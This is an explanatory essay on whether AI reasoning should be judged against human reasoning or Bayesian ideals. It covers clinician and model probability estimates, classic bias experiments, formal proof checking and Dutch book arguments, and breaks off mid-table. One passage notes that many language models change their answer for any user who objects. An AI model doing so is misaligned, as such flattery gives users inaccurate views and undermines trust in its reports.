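# Rationality as a standard for AI, and what it takes for a machine's beliefs to match reality

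## Belief, rationality and the two possible standards

Rationality is the quality of believing and choosing sensibly, given the information one has. People who assess how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons mostly compare it with either human reasoners or a formal ideal that philosophers and statisticians have built from probability theory. This ideal is called Bayesian after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other, and meeting either one does not guarantee that the answer is true.

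In a national survey, 553 clinicians read about a patient and estimated the chance that she had breast cancer after a positive test. Their median answer was 50%. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same case 100 times to o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median answer was 2.8%. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions or carry out tasks. It picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time.

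Suppose one doctor says 50%, one run of the model says 2.8%, and someone has to decide which of them reasoned well. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, explains that an expert panel worked out a reference range from the medical literature. The range was 3% to 9%, so both answers miss it, though the model's is very close. In another of the survey's cases, which seemed to concern a urinary tract infection, the model's median after a positive test was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%, but the reference range ended at 8.3%. A judge who scored the model by its closeness to doctors would therefore pass it on the second case, where it was badly wrong, and fail it on the first, despite its nearly correct answer.

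Scoring by closeness to the right answer also has a weakness, because a reasoner can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. In a 2026 study at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, language models were good at naming the final diagnosis when they had complete data. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases a doctor starts from.

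### Credences and Bayes' theorem

To believe something, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be the case. The belief need not be weighty or even present to mind; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) offers as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, the thing that "snow is white" and its German translation both express. (Whether a language model believes anything is a dispute of its own; for now "the model's credence" just means the number it states.)

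The doctor neither believes nor disbelieves that her patient has cancer, so plain belief is too coarse to describe her view. She has a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). As Michael Titelbaum explains in his textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a credence concerns only how someone takes the world to be, so a patient can dread a result and have a very low credence in it.

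Probability theory rests on three rules, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set down in 1933 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives in symbols. Write Cr(A) for a person's credence in the proposition A. Then:

1. Cr(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is true in every possibility, Cr(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

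Credences that obey these rules are coherent. Exactly one of A and not-A must be true, so a person's credences in the two must add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.61 in rain tomorrow and 0.4 in no rain breaks the rules, because the two add up to 1.01. Why anyone should follow the rules is a separate question, and the best-known answer is that breaking them leaves a person open to a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

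Bayes' theorem takes one more ingredient, the conditional credence Cr(H | E): how strongly a person believes a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties it to ordinary credences by a ratio, which holds whenever Cr(E) is not zero:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

The same ratio with the letters exchanged gives Cr(E | H) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(H), or, after multiplying both sides by Cr(H):

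Cr(H and E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H)

Putting this into the top of the first ratio yields the theorem:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

The bottom line can look mysterious, since few people have a ready credence in "the test comes back positive". The third rule supplies it. A positive result comes either with the disease or without it, and never both, so:

Cr(E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) + Cr(E | not-H) × Cr(not-H)

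So far this is arithmetic about one person's credences at one moment. To turn it into a rule for learning, we need a further principle, called conditioning. It says that when a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her previous credence in H given E. Her credence in H before the evidence is the prior, and her credence in H afterwards is the posterior.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer supplies a standard example. In Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, 1% of the women in a region have breast cancer, a mammogram comes back positive for 90% of those who have it, and it also comes back positive for 9% of those who do not. A woman tests positive. Her chance of having cancer is

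(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

or about 9%. Counting heads makes this easier to see. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of those test positive; of the 990 without it, about 89 test positive as well. Conditioning on the positive result means crossing out the roughly 902 women who tested negative and looking at who remains, and nine of the remaining 98 have cancer. The test is a decent one. Healthy women simply outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the healthy makes a bigger group than nearly all of the sick.

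The posterior depends heavily on the prior. With the same test and a prior of 10%, the posterior would be about 53%. Before any test, the surveyed clinicians' median estimate of the chance of cancer was 5%, while the reference range was 0.2% to 0.3%. A doctor who starts at 5% and conditions correctly on a test of this quality ends at about 34%. On these figures, a good part of the doctors' error came from their priors, and the rest from how much they updated.

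### Fitting together and fitting the evidence

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, distinguish structural rationality, which is how well a believer's attitudes fit with one another, from substantive rationality, which is how well they fit the evidence or reasons there are. In their example, Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence, and his three beliefs contradict one another. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but concludes that he can fly. Tim is structurally rational because his beliefs are consistent, but he is substantively irrational because they go against the evidence, and he holds one more absurd belief than Tom.

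The medical survey contains a case close to Tim's. In the urinary case, o1-preview's median estimates were 15% before the test, 90% after a positive result and 1% after a negative one. A coherent believer's prior must be an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. She could hold all three of these estimates if her credence in a positive result were about 0.16. But all three were well above the reference ranges, which were 0–1%, 0–8.3% and 0–0.1%. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar pattern in the older model GPT-4 and offered an explanation. The question mentioned a urinary infection, but the patient it described had only bacteria in the urine and no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, while the model probably took the label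 for granted. If o1-preview made the same mistake, it reasoned consistently from a premise that the case notes contradicted.

The clinicians' median estimates for breast cancer fail the same check. They were 5% before the test, 50% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Someone could coherently hold all three only if she was certain that the result would be negative. The medians summarize 553 people's answers, though, so they don't show that any one clinician held all three beliefs.

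Beliefs can also be well supported individually but fail to fit together. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in rain, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in no rain. Then 0.61 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are each reasonable, but a person who holds both is incoherent because they add up to more than 1. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), and it depends on the contested assumption that the same evidence can permit different credences. The distinction between the two kinds of rationality is also contested. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence, and others think the two kinds are ultimately the same.

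The difference affects how people test a machine, whatever terms they use for it. An examiner can check coherence from the answers alone, without knowing any medicine. To check whether the answers fit the evidence, she has to know what information the machine had and what conclusions that information supported.

Both kinds of rationality apply to actions as well as beliefs, and actions and beliefs need to be judged separately. A doctor with a well-founded credence of 9% in cancer still has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and that decision also depends on how bad a missed tumour or a needless operation would be. This is why doctors keep lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are worth ruling out even when they are improbable. Someone can also act foolishly on faultless beliefs. Fogal and Worsnip imagine Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, though it gives her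 no great pleasure and serves no purpose. She need not be mistaken about anything. The standards for AI discussed here are mainly standards for belief, and a system could meet them all and still pursue something pointless or harmful.

### The map and the territory

A belief can be coherent and well supported but still false. In one of Fogal and Worsnip's cases, a customer orders a gin and tonic, and the barman hands over a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. The customer is perfectly rational in believing, falsely, that it is gin.

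Writers often distinguish this third kind of success from the other two by comparing a person's beliefs to a map and the world to the territory it depicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, develops the comparison in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, starting with a test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it. Children under four typically answer "the box", because they keep track only of where the marble is. Older children also keep track of where Sally thinks it is, so they can see that her map no longer matches the territory.

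Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that has stored a 98% probability that it is daytime and the sky is clear. Someone ships the computer to another continent, and its camera shows a black sky instead of the blue one the AI had predicted. The stored belief led to the prediction but had no effect on the image, which depended on the actual sky. Overwriting the stored probability would make the belief match reality without changing the sky.

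The comparison shows why coherence cannot be enough. A mapmaker in a closed room can draw streets that join up perfectly but match no real city. Yudkowsky points out that somebody has to go and look at the buildings for the map to match, so that what is drawn depends on what is there. Information theory can measure this dependence in bits. The comparison has limits as an account of the mind. Moving a mountain on a map changes every distance to it at once, while people often change one belief without changing the beliefs that follow from it. A single map also cannot show a contradiction, so it would take two to represent Tom's beliefs.

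### What "human rationality" means

"Human rationality" can mean how people actually reason, how the best reasoners think, or an ideal that people have set for themselves but do not live up to. Whether it is a good enough standard for AI depends on which of these the term means.

The way people ordinarily reason is a low standard, at least for probabilities. When Gigerenzer put the mammogram problem to 160 gynaecologists, 60% thought the answer was 80% to 90%, and another 19% thought it was 1%. The survey of 553 clinicians included a similar exercise with made-up numbers, in which the right answer was 2%. Rodman and colleagues report that the clinicians' median answer was 95% and GPT-4's was 2%. A developer who aimed for human-like answers to such questions would make the machine worse.

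The best human reasoning is a more demanding standard, but people who fall short of it can sometimes learn to meet it. After one training session on counting people instead of working with percentages, 87% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists could do the calculation. In harder work, where no formula gives the answer, skilled people are often the only comparison available. Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 76 real emergency cases, all working from the written record alone. With only the information from the first triage, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. By the time of admission, the figures were 81.6% for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. Experts remain a useful benchmark here, but comparison with them can't measure how much a model that has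 surpassed them still needs to improve.

The ideal has no such ceiling. It consists of the probability rules and conditioning, so "human rationality" in this sense is the formal standard, and is human only in that people thought of it. No person has ever met it. Taken literally, it requires credences exact to any number of decimal places and certainty about every truth of logic, and critics have objected that a standard nobody can meet can't be a norm for us. That objection may have less force for machines, though they too have finite memory and time. Even for a machine without those limits, the standard would have another shortcoming, because the rules constrain how credences fit together and how they change but put very little constraint on where they start. With a strange enough prior, Tim could go on believing that he can fly without breaking any of the rules.

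## Human reasoning as the yardstick

### Why a machine might have to reason like a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game that a machine wins if its answers pass for a person's. Turing saw that fast, faultless arithmetic would give the machine away, and suggested that it should make deliberate mistakes. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that AI as a whole also uses people as its standard for rationality. Psychologists use the word to mean how people ought to reason, and find that people often fall short of it. AI researchers also treat rationality as a norm, but Besold and Uckelman think the field bases that norm on how people actually reason.

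The argument starts from the claim that unpredictable agents are frightening and hard to work with, so designers aim for reasoning that users will find familiar. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more lifelike, until the robots are almost human and sympathy turns to revulsion, a dip he called the uncanny valley. Besold and Uckelman extend this idea from looks to reasoning. They argue that because people fall short of ideal rationality, a perfectly rational machine would not reason as they do and would fall into the valley. To avoid this, a designer has to copy human reasoning, including its faults.

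*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines rationality without mentioning people. Under its definition, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. Russell and Norvig distinguish this goal from imitating human thought or behaviour. They compare it to the history of flight, in which engineers succeeded once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics.

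That looks like a plain counterexample, and Besold and Uckelman have two answers to it. The first is that maximizing utility, treated as a norm for conduct, is what utilitarian ethics demands, so the definition leaves no room for acting rationally but unethically. They would call such agents "ethical" instead. This seems to conflate the utilitarian's goal, which is the welfare of everyone affected, with a performance measure, which can count anything, including chess games won or wallets stolen. Their second and better answer is that ordinary talk of rationality covers more than reaching a goal. It includes curiosity, reasoning by analogy, and asking whether the goal was worth having. Talia, who counts blades of grass, could pass Russell and Norvig's test. This is a reason to want a richer ideal, but it doesn't justify copying human mistakes.

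Only the uncanny valley provides that reason, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Besold and Uckelman acknowledge that the evidence for the valley is inconsistent. They also exempt AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, and pocket calculators, because people want correct results from a calculator and don't care how it gets them. That exemption is hard to limit to calculators. A doctor who asks a machine for the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram wants the answer 9%, even if 80% would be a more human answer.

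### Linda, the engineers and the lawyers

Much of what psychologists know about how human reasoning falls short of the rational ideal goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1983 they described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

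The probability rules forbid this. Write T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". A bank teller is either a feminist or not, and never both, so by the third rule:

Cr(T) = Cr(T and F) + Cr(T and not-F)

The last term cannot be less than 0, so Cr(T and F) cannot exceed Cr(T). Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

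In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people use prior information. They told one group of students that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The average estimate was 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. When students had no sketch to read, they answered correctly.

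Bayes' theorem determines how far apart the two groups' answers should have been. The calculation is simplest in odds, the credence in a hypothesis divided by the credence in its negation. A given sketch multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups, so their final odds should differ by the same ratio as their starting odds. The starting odds are 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, a ratio of about 5.4. If a sketch leaves someone at even odds when engineers are scarce, it should leave her at 5.4 to 1, or about 84%, when they are common. Psychologists call the failure to make this adjustment base-rate neglect, and the gynaecologists who answered "80% to 90%" to the mammogram problem show the same pattern.

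### Whether the mistakes are mistakes

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. In his view, the norms of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases. Theorists build the norms from these intuitions, much as linguists build a grammar from native speakers' judgements. No survey could show that English speakers in general are wrong about English grammar. Similarly, Cohen thought, answers marked wrong in the laboratory reflect lapses of attention, a lack of schooling, or an experimenter who has applied the wrong norm. If he is right, human reasoning is the yardstick for machines after all, in the form of people's considered judgement rather than their quick answers.

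Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised the main difficulty in 1980. Some people reflect on the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely, and still accept it, which doesn't make it a good principle. Tversky and Kahneman found something similar with the Linda problem. They showed 58 students two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and one that Linda is more like a feminist bank teller, and 65% preferred the second. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Besold and Uckelman discuss, defines behaviour as rational for a person who does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The students who preferred the second argument would be rational by that definition. It would be hard to apply to language models, because many of them change their answer for any user who objects.

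Gerd Gigerenzer disputed the norm by which the Linda answers were judged wrong. "Probable" has several meanings in ordinary English, including "plausible", and a student who reads it that way breaks no rule of probability. One respectable view of probability also holds that the rules apply only to frequencies in a series of cases, and Linda is a single case. Gigerenzer also pointed out that fewer people commit the fallacy when they think in counts. The evidence includes a result from Tversky and Kahneman themselves. When they asked about men in a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for "has had a heart attack", but 25% made the mistake when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description.

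Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that a smaller illusion is still an illusion. Their 1983 paper had already tested a version of the problem without the word "probable". They offered 60 students a choice of bets on Linda with a prize of $10, and 56% bet that she was a feminist bank teller. A bet that she was a bank teller wins whenever that one does, and in some other cases too, so the meaning of "probable" can't explain their choice. A good part of the effect therefore seems to be a real error, though the drop from 85% to 56% suggests that Gigerenzer was right about the rest.

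Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared the people who make these mistakes with those who don't. Of 150 students who did the Linda problem, 121 committed the fallacy, and their average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, was 82 points below that of the 29 who avoided it. It would be odd for abler students to favor the textbook answer if the norm were wrong or the question misleading. On some base-rate problems, however, the abler students showed no such preference for the Bayesian answer. Critics replied that able students may be better at guessing what a tester wants, and that a whole class of clever people can share an error. The correlation is evidence about which answer people accept after careful thought, but it can't make that answer correct, and it offers no guidance on machines that outdo the ablest students.

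### People and models on the same questions

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used the answers of 553 Americans from a study run shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities for statements such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". The researchers then put the same items to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 553 separate sessions. In each, they told the model to answer as someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and as if the election result were still unknown. They let it see only its last seven answers, to imitate human memory.

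| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the credences in "Trump wins" and "Biden wins" the same state, added together | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Judgements that put "A and B" above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that put "A and B" above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Judgements that put "A or B" below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5's answers differed greatly from those of the people it was imitating, and nearly all of the difference was improvement. Measured against human performance, that is either a failure of imitation or a triumph, depending on the purpose. Neither verdict reveals that the model broke an elementary rule of probability in almost a fifth of its judgements about "A and B". Coherent answers can also be poor forecasts. On average, GPT-5 put Trump's chance of winning Georgia about ten points above Biden's, but Biden won the state.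 The model had been told to ignore the result, so this does not necessarily reflect a gap in its knowledge. To test whether knowing the result had kept the error rates low, Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task with the unnamed candidates of 2028, and the model made even fewer errors.

Earlier models had done better on the classic questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen questions that psychologists designed to expose human biases. They asked each question 100 times and classed every answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake), or neither. Ten of the questions were about beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Meta's Llama 3 70B to five. All four avoided the conjunction fallacy every time, but that question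 may have been in their training data, since it comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper and appears in many textbooks. GPT-5 is newer than any of these models, and its errors on the election questions suggest that a perfect score on a famous problem is weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

On the engineers and lawyers problem, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama used the base rate all 100 times. Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer. It made the usual human mistake 10% of the time, and the other 90% of its answers were wrong in other ways. Someone who checked only for known human biases would have missed most of its errors.

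The remaining six questions were about preferences, and there the larger models were more like people. In one question, the model has received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000. In a paired question, it has received $2,000 and can either give back $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain amount in the first and the coin toss in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time, and Llama 3 70B never did. It is hard to see why differing from people here would be a mistake. Some of the study's other labels are more debatable, such as counting an aversion to bets with unknown odds as irrational. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice, does not allow for this aversion, but some decision theorists would say the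 theory is at fault.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve the models' beliefs. They also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3%. But giving it a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers to three questions about risk by about 29%.

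In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that newer models differ more sharply from one another. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, varying the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated or had to be inferred from past outcomes. They compared both groups with an imaginary agent who always takes the higher average payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent's. The correlations for conversational models were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average payoff. The conversational models' choices didn't match people's closely either.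 None of the leading models had a correlation with people above 0.42, and reversing the order of the options or recasting gains as losses swayed the conversational models more than it swayed people.

A choice that differs from what people would choose, or from what would maximize the average payoff, isn't automatically an error. Someone who prefers a certain $500 to a 60% chance of $1,000 gives up $100 on average, but may need the $500 for rent. A choice that changes because the options have swapped places is much harder to defend, and an examiner can detect it without comparing it to either standard.

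The same experiment bears on the fear that a machine unlike us would be unpredictable. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers to the choices of each model and of the people. When the odds were stated, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 to 1 with the choices of the leading reasoning models, 0.79 with people's, and 0.55 to 0.87 with those of the conversational models. The least human-like models were therefore the easiest to predict, at least with this formula. More reasoning doesn't always make models less like people, though. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a task in which models had to gather evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved their conclusions but only slightly improved their evidence gathering, and it made the way they weighed evidence more like people's.

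Most everyday inferences come without stated odds. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 of them for *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. For example, given a drought in a region, how likely is it that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated? Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. The human ratings were spread out, but their averages were stable. When new participants rated a sample of 30 inferences, their averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals. The models agreed with people on what was very likely or very unlikely, but they seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and their repeated ratings almost never varied as much as those of different people. Neither raising the randomness of the models' output nor asking them to play different characters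 fixed this.

The narrow spread is a fault only for some purposes, such as using a model in place of a sample of survey respondents, which requires variety. But 28 people vary because they hold different credences about the drought, and one person's reasoning would be no better if she gave a different number each time she was asked. The lack of middling ratings is more worrying, because it fits other findings that language models are overconfident. These data can't show that it is an error, because nobody counted how often crops perish in droughts of this kind, so the ratings can only be compared with people's opinions.

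### Standards that don't depend on agreement

Human performance can help evaluators choose test questions, but it doesn't determine the correct answers. The University of Sydney opinion piece *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it misleading to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. The exam includes questions about ancient Palmyrene script and hummingbird tendons, which hardly anyone can answer. Questions that nearly everyone finds easy can be just as revealing. When a model gets one of those wrong, its disagreement with people is an error only because the people are right. The comparison with people makes the error surprising, since someone who had seen a model do hard mathematics might never think to check whether it could also do something easy.

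In mathematics, a proof can be checked without relying on anyone's agreement. A mathematician or a machine can write it in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a program to check each step against fixed rules. Agreement among experts is less dependable. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, but the proof had a gap in the quasithin case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004. Until then, a machine that used the announcement as its yardstick would have counted an incomplete proof as complete.

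A formal verification system built by the company Axiom Math found a gap in a proof about rational belief. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune story, the system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the assumption, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. They may well be right, but they were relying on Aumann's judgement, and a formal proof is supposed to make that unnecessary.

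Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that the company's model Claude completed in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows that a bug in Lean let through a bogus proof of the same theorem that was only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A more basic limit is that even a perfect checker can establish only that a conclusion follows from the axioms, and axioms can't settle a question such as whether a patient has cancer.

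For questions of that kind, a developer can still set a standard other than human agreement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means roughly that claims it makes with 70% confidence should turn out true 70% of the time. Anthropic wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should also admit when it doesn't know, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and examine convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones. These are aims for training, not evidence of how the models behave. Some claims can be scored against events, as in forecasting contests between people and machines. For many others, somebody has to judge what the evidence supports, so the assessment still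 depends on human judgement.

### What a human yardstick is good for

A doctor can't use an answer well if she can't follow the reasoning behind it. Besold and Uckelman cite research on medical decisions that expects people to trust a prediction more when they understand the model that made it. They add that we want machines that can respond to good arguments as well as make them. In the urinary case, a doctor who could see that the model had assumed the label "infection" was correct could have told it that the patient had no symptoms. This is the best reason for wanting a machine to reason in a recognizably human way. A machine can give reasons that people can follow and dispute without neglecting base rates.

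People and machines also need to mean the same thing by their words. Much of the argument about Linda was over what students took "probable" to mean, and anyone who scores a model's "80%" faces the same problem. Kamath and colleagues gave their models the same written guide to the rating scale as their human participants, which made the two sets of numbers easier to compare. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude in words normally used for people, such as "wisdom", partly because a model that learned from human text will probably reason with human concepts. Even a charge of incoherence depends on shared meanings, because a model that used "and" to mean something else might not be committing the conjunction fallacy when it appeared to.

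Anthropologists have long had to interpret practices that look irrational to outsiders. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) argue that the methods social scientists developed for this can help with language models, which behave impressively one moment and bizarrely the next. An interpreter first looks for beliefs and aims that would make sense of the behaviour, such as a belief in the label in the urinary case. This search sometimes fails. For example, no sensible belief about two gambles explains why a model prefers whichever one comes first. Browning and Theunissen think that in some cases it is better to stop looking for reasons and explain the behaviour in non-rational terms, as one would explain a fault in a camera.

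## Why a believer's probabilities should fit together

The students who bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller broke a rule of probability. That counts against them only if they had some reason to follow the rule. Philosophers and mathematicians have based arguments for following it on the bets a person would accept, the accuracy of her beliefs, and the idea of measuring belief with numbers. None of these arguments depends on the believer being human, so they might also apply to a machine.

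### The Dutch book

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If her credence in an event is also the price she thinks fair for a $1 ticket on it, she will pay 60 cents for the first ticket and 50 cents for the second. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.10, gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. This is called a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss.

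The rain ticket is "fair" in the sense that, by her own credence, her average gain is zero: she has a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents. If her credences added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. He would pay her 90 cents for the pair, and she would owe him $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookmaker can exploit a breach of any of the three rules. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth would sell him, for 90 cents, a ticket that is certain to pay $1. Someone with a credence below 0 in a claim would pay him to take a ticket on it, and would owe him another $1 if the claim were true. If A and B cannot both be true, and her credence in "A or B" is not the sum of her credences in A and in B, the bookmaker buys from her whichever is cheaper, a ticket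 on "A or B" or separate tickets on A and on B, and sells her the other. The payouts cancel, and he keeps the difference in price. The Dutch book theorem generalizes these cases by showing that anyone who bets at credences that break the rules is open to a sure loss.

The idea goes back to a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it in passing. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. He identified a person's credences with the odds at which she would bet, and called them coherent if nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

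On its own, the theorem gives no reason to be coherent, because coherent people might be just as open to a guaranteed loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, which rules this out. If a person's credences obey the rules, then any finite collection of bets she considers fair has an average result of zero, weighted by those credences. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average, so she couldn't consider all of its bets fair.

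### Declining to bet

An obvious objection is that the woman may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to deal with him if she does. She might even profit from her incoherence. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that if the bookmaker bought the two tickets from her at her own prices, she would be certain to gain 10 cents. He called such a set of bets a Czech book. His answer is that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, so a coherent person would also take a sure gain when somebody offered it. Incoherence therefore gives her no special advantage, but it still exposes her to a sure loss that a coherent person would avoid.

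Another difficulty is that a person may be willing to take either of two bets but not both. The encyclopedia's example is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would gladly risk $2 on either bet, but he refuses to take both because he might lose both and have to walk home, not because of his credences.

Many defenders of the argument reply that the sure loss only illustrates an inconsistency that existed before anyone offered a bet, a reading Brian Skyrms attributes to Ramsey. The rain ticket and the no-rain ticket together are worth exactly a dollar, since one of them must pay. Yet the woman values this dollar at $1.10 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. Her valuation depends on how someone describes the same thing to her, much as some conversational models' choices depended on the order of the options. Brad Armendt calls this a divided mind. If she refused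 to bet, her valuations would still be inconsistent, though the inconsistency would be harder to see.

This answers the objection about refusing to bet, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The woman values tickets inconsistently, which shows a fault in her credences only if they ought to determine the prices she thinks fair. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that such arguments rely on connecting beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of how well someone believes. A person or a forecasting program could have views about the weather but no interest in money.

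### Being less accurate whatever happens

The accuracy argument does without bets. It assumes only that a credence is better the closer it comes to the truth, where the ideal is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The Brier score, which forecasters also use to grade predictions, measures the shortfall by squaring the distance from the ideal and adding up the squares. A lower score is better. If it rains, the woman's credences of 0.6 and 0.5 score

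(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41

Compare her with someone who has credences of 0.55 and 0.45:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

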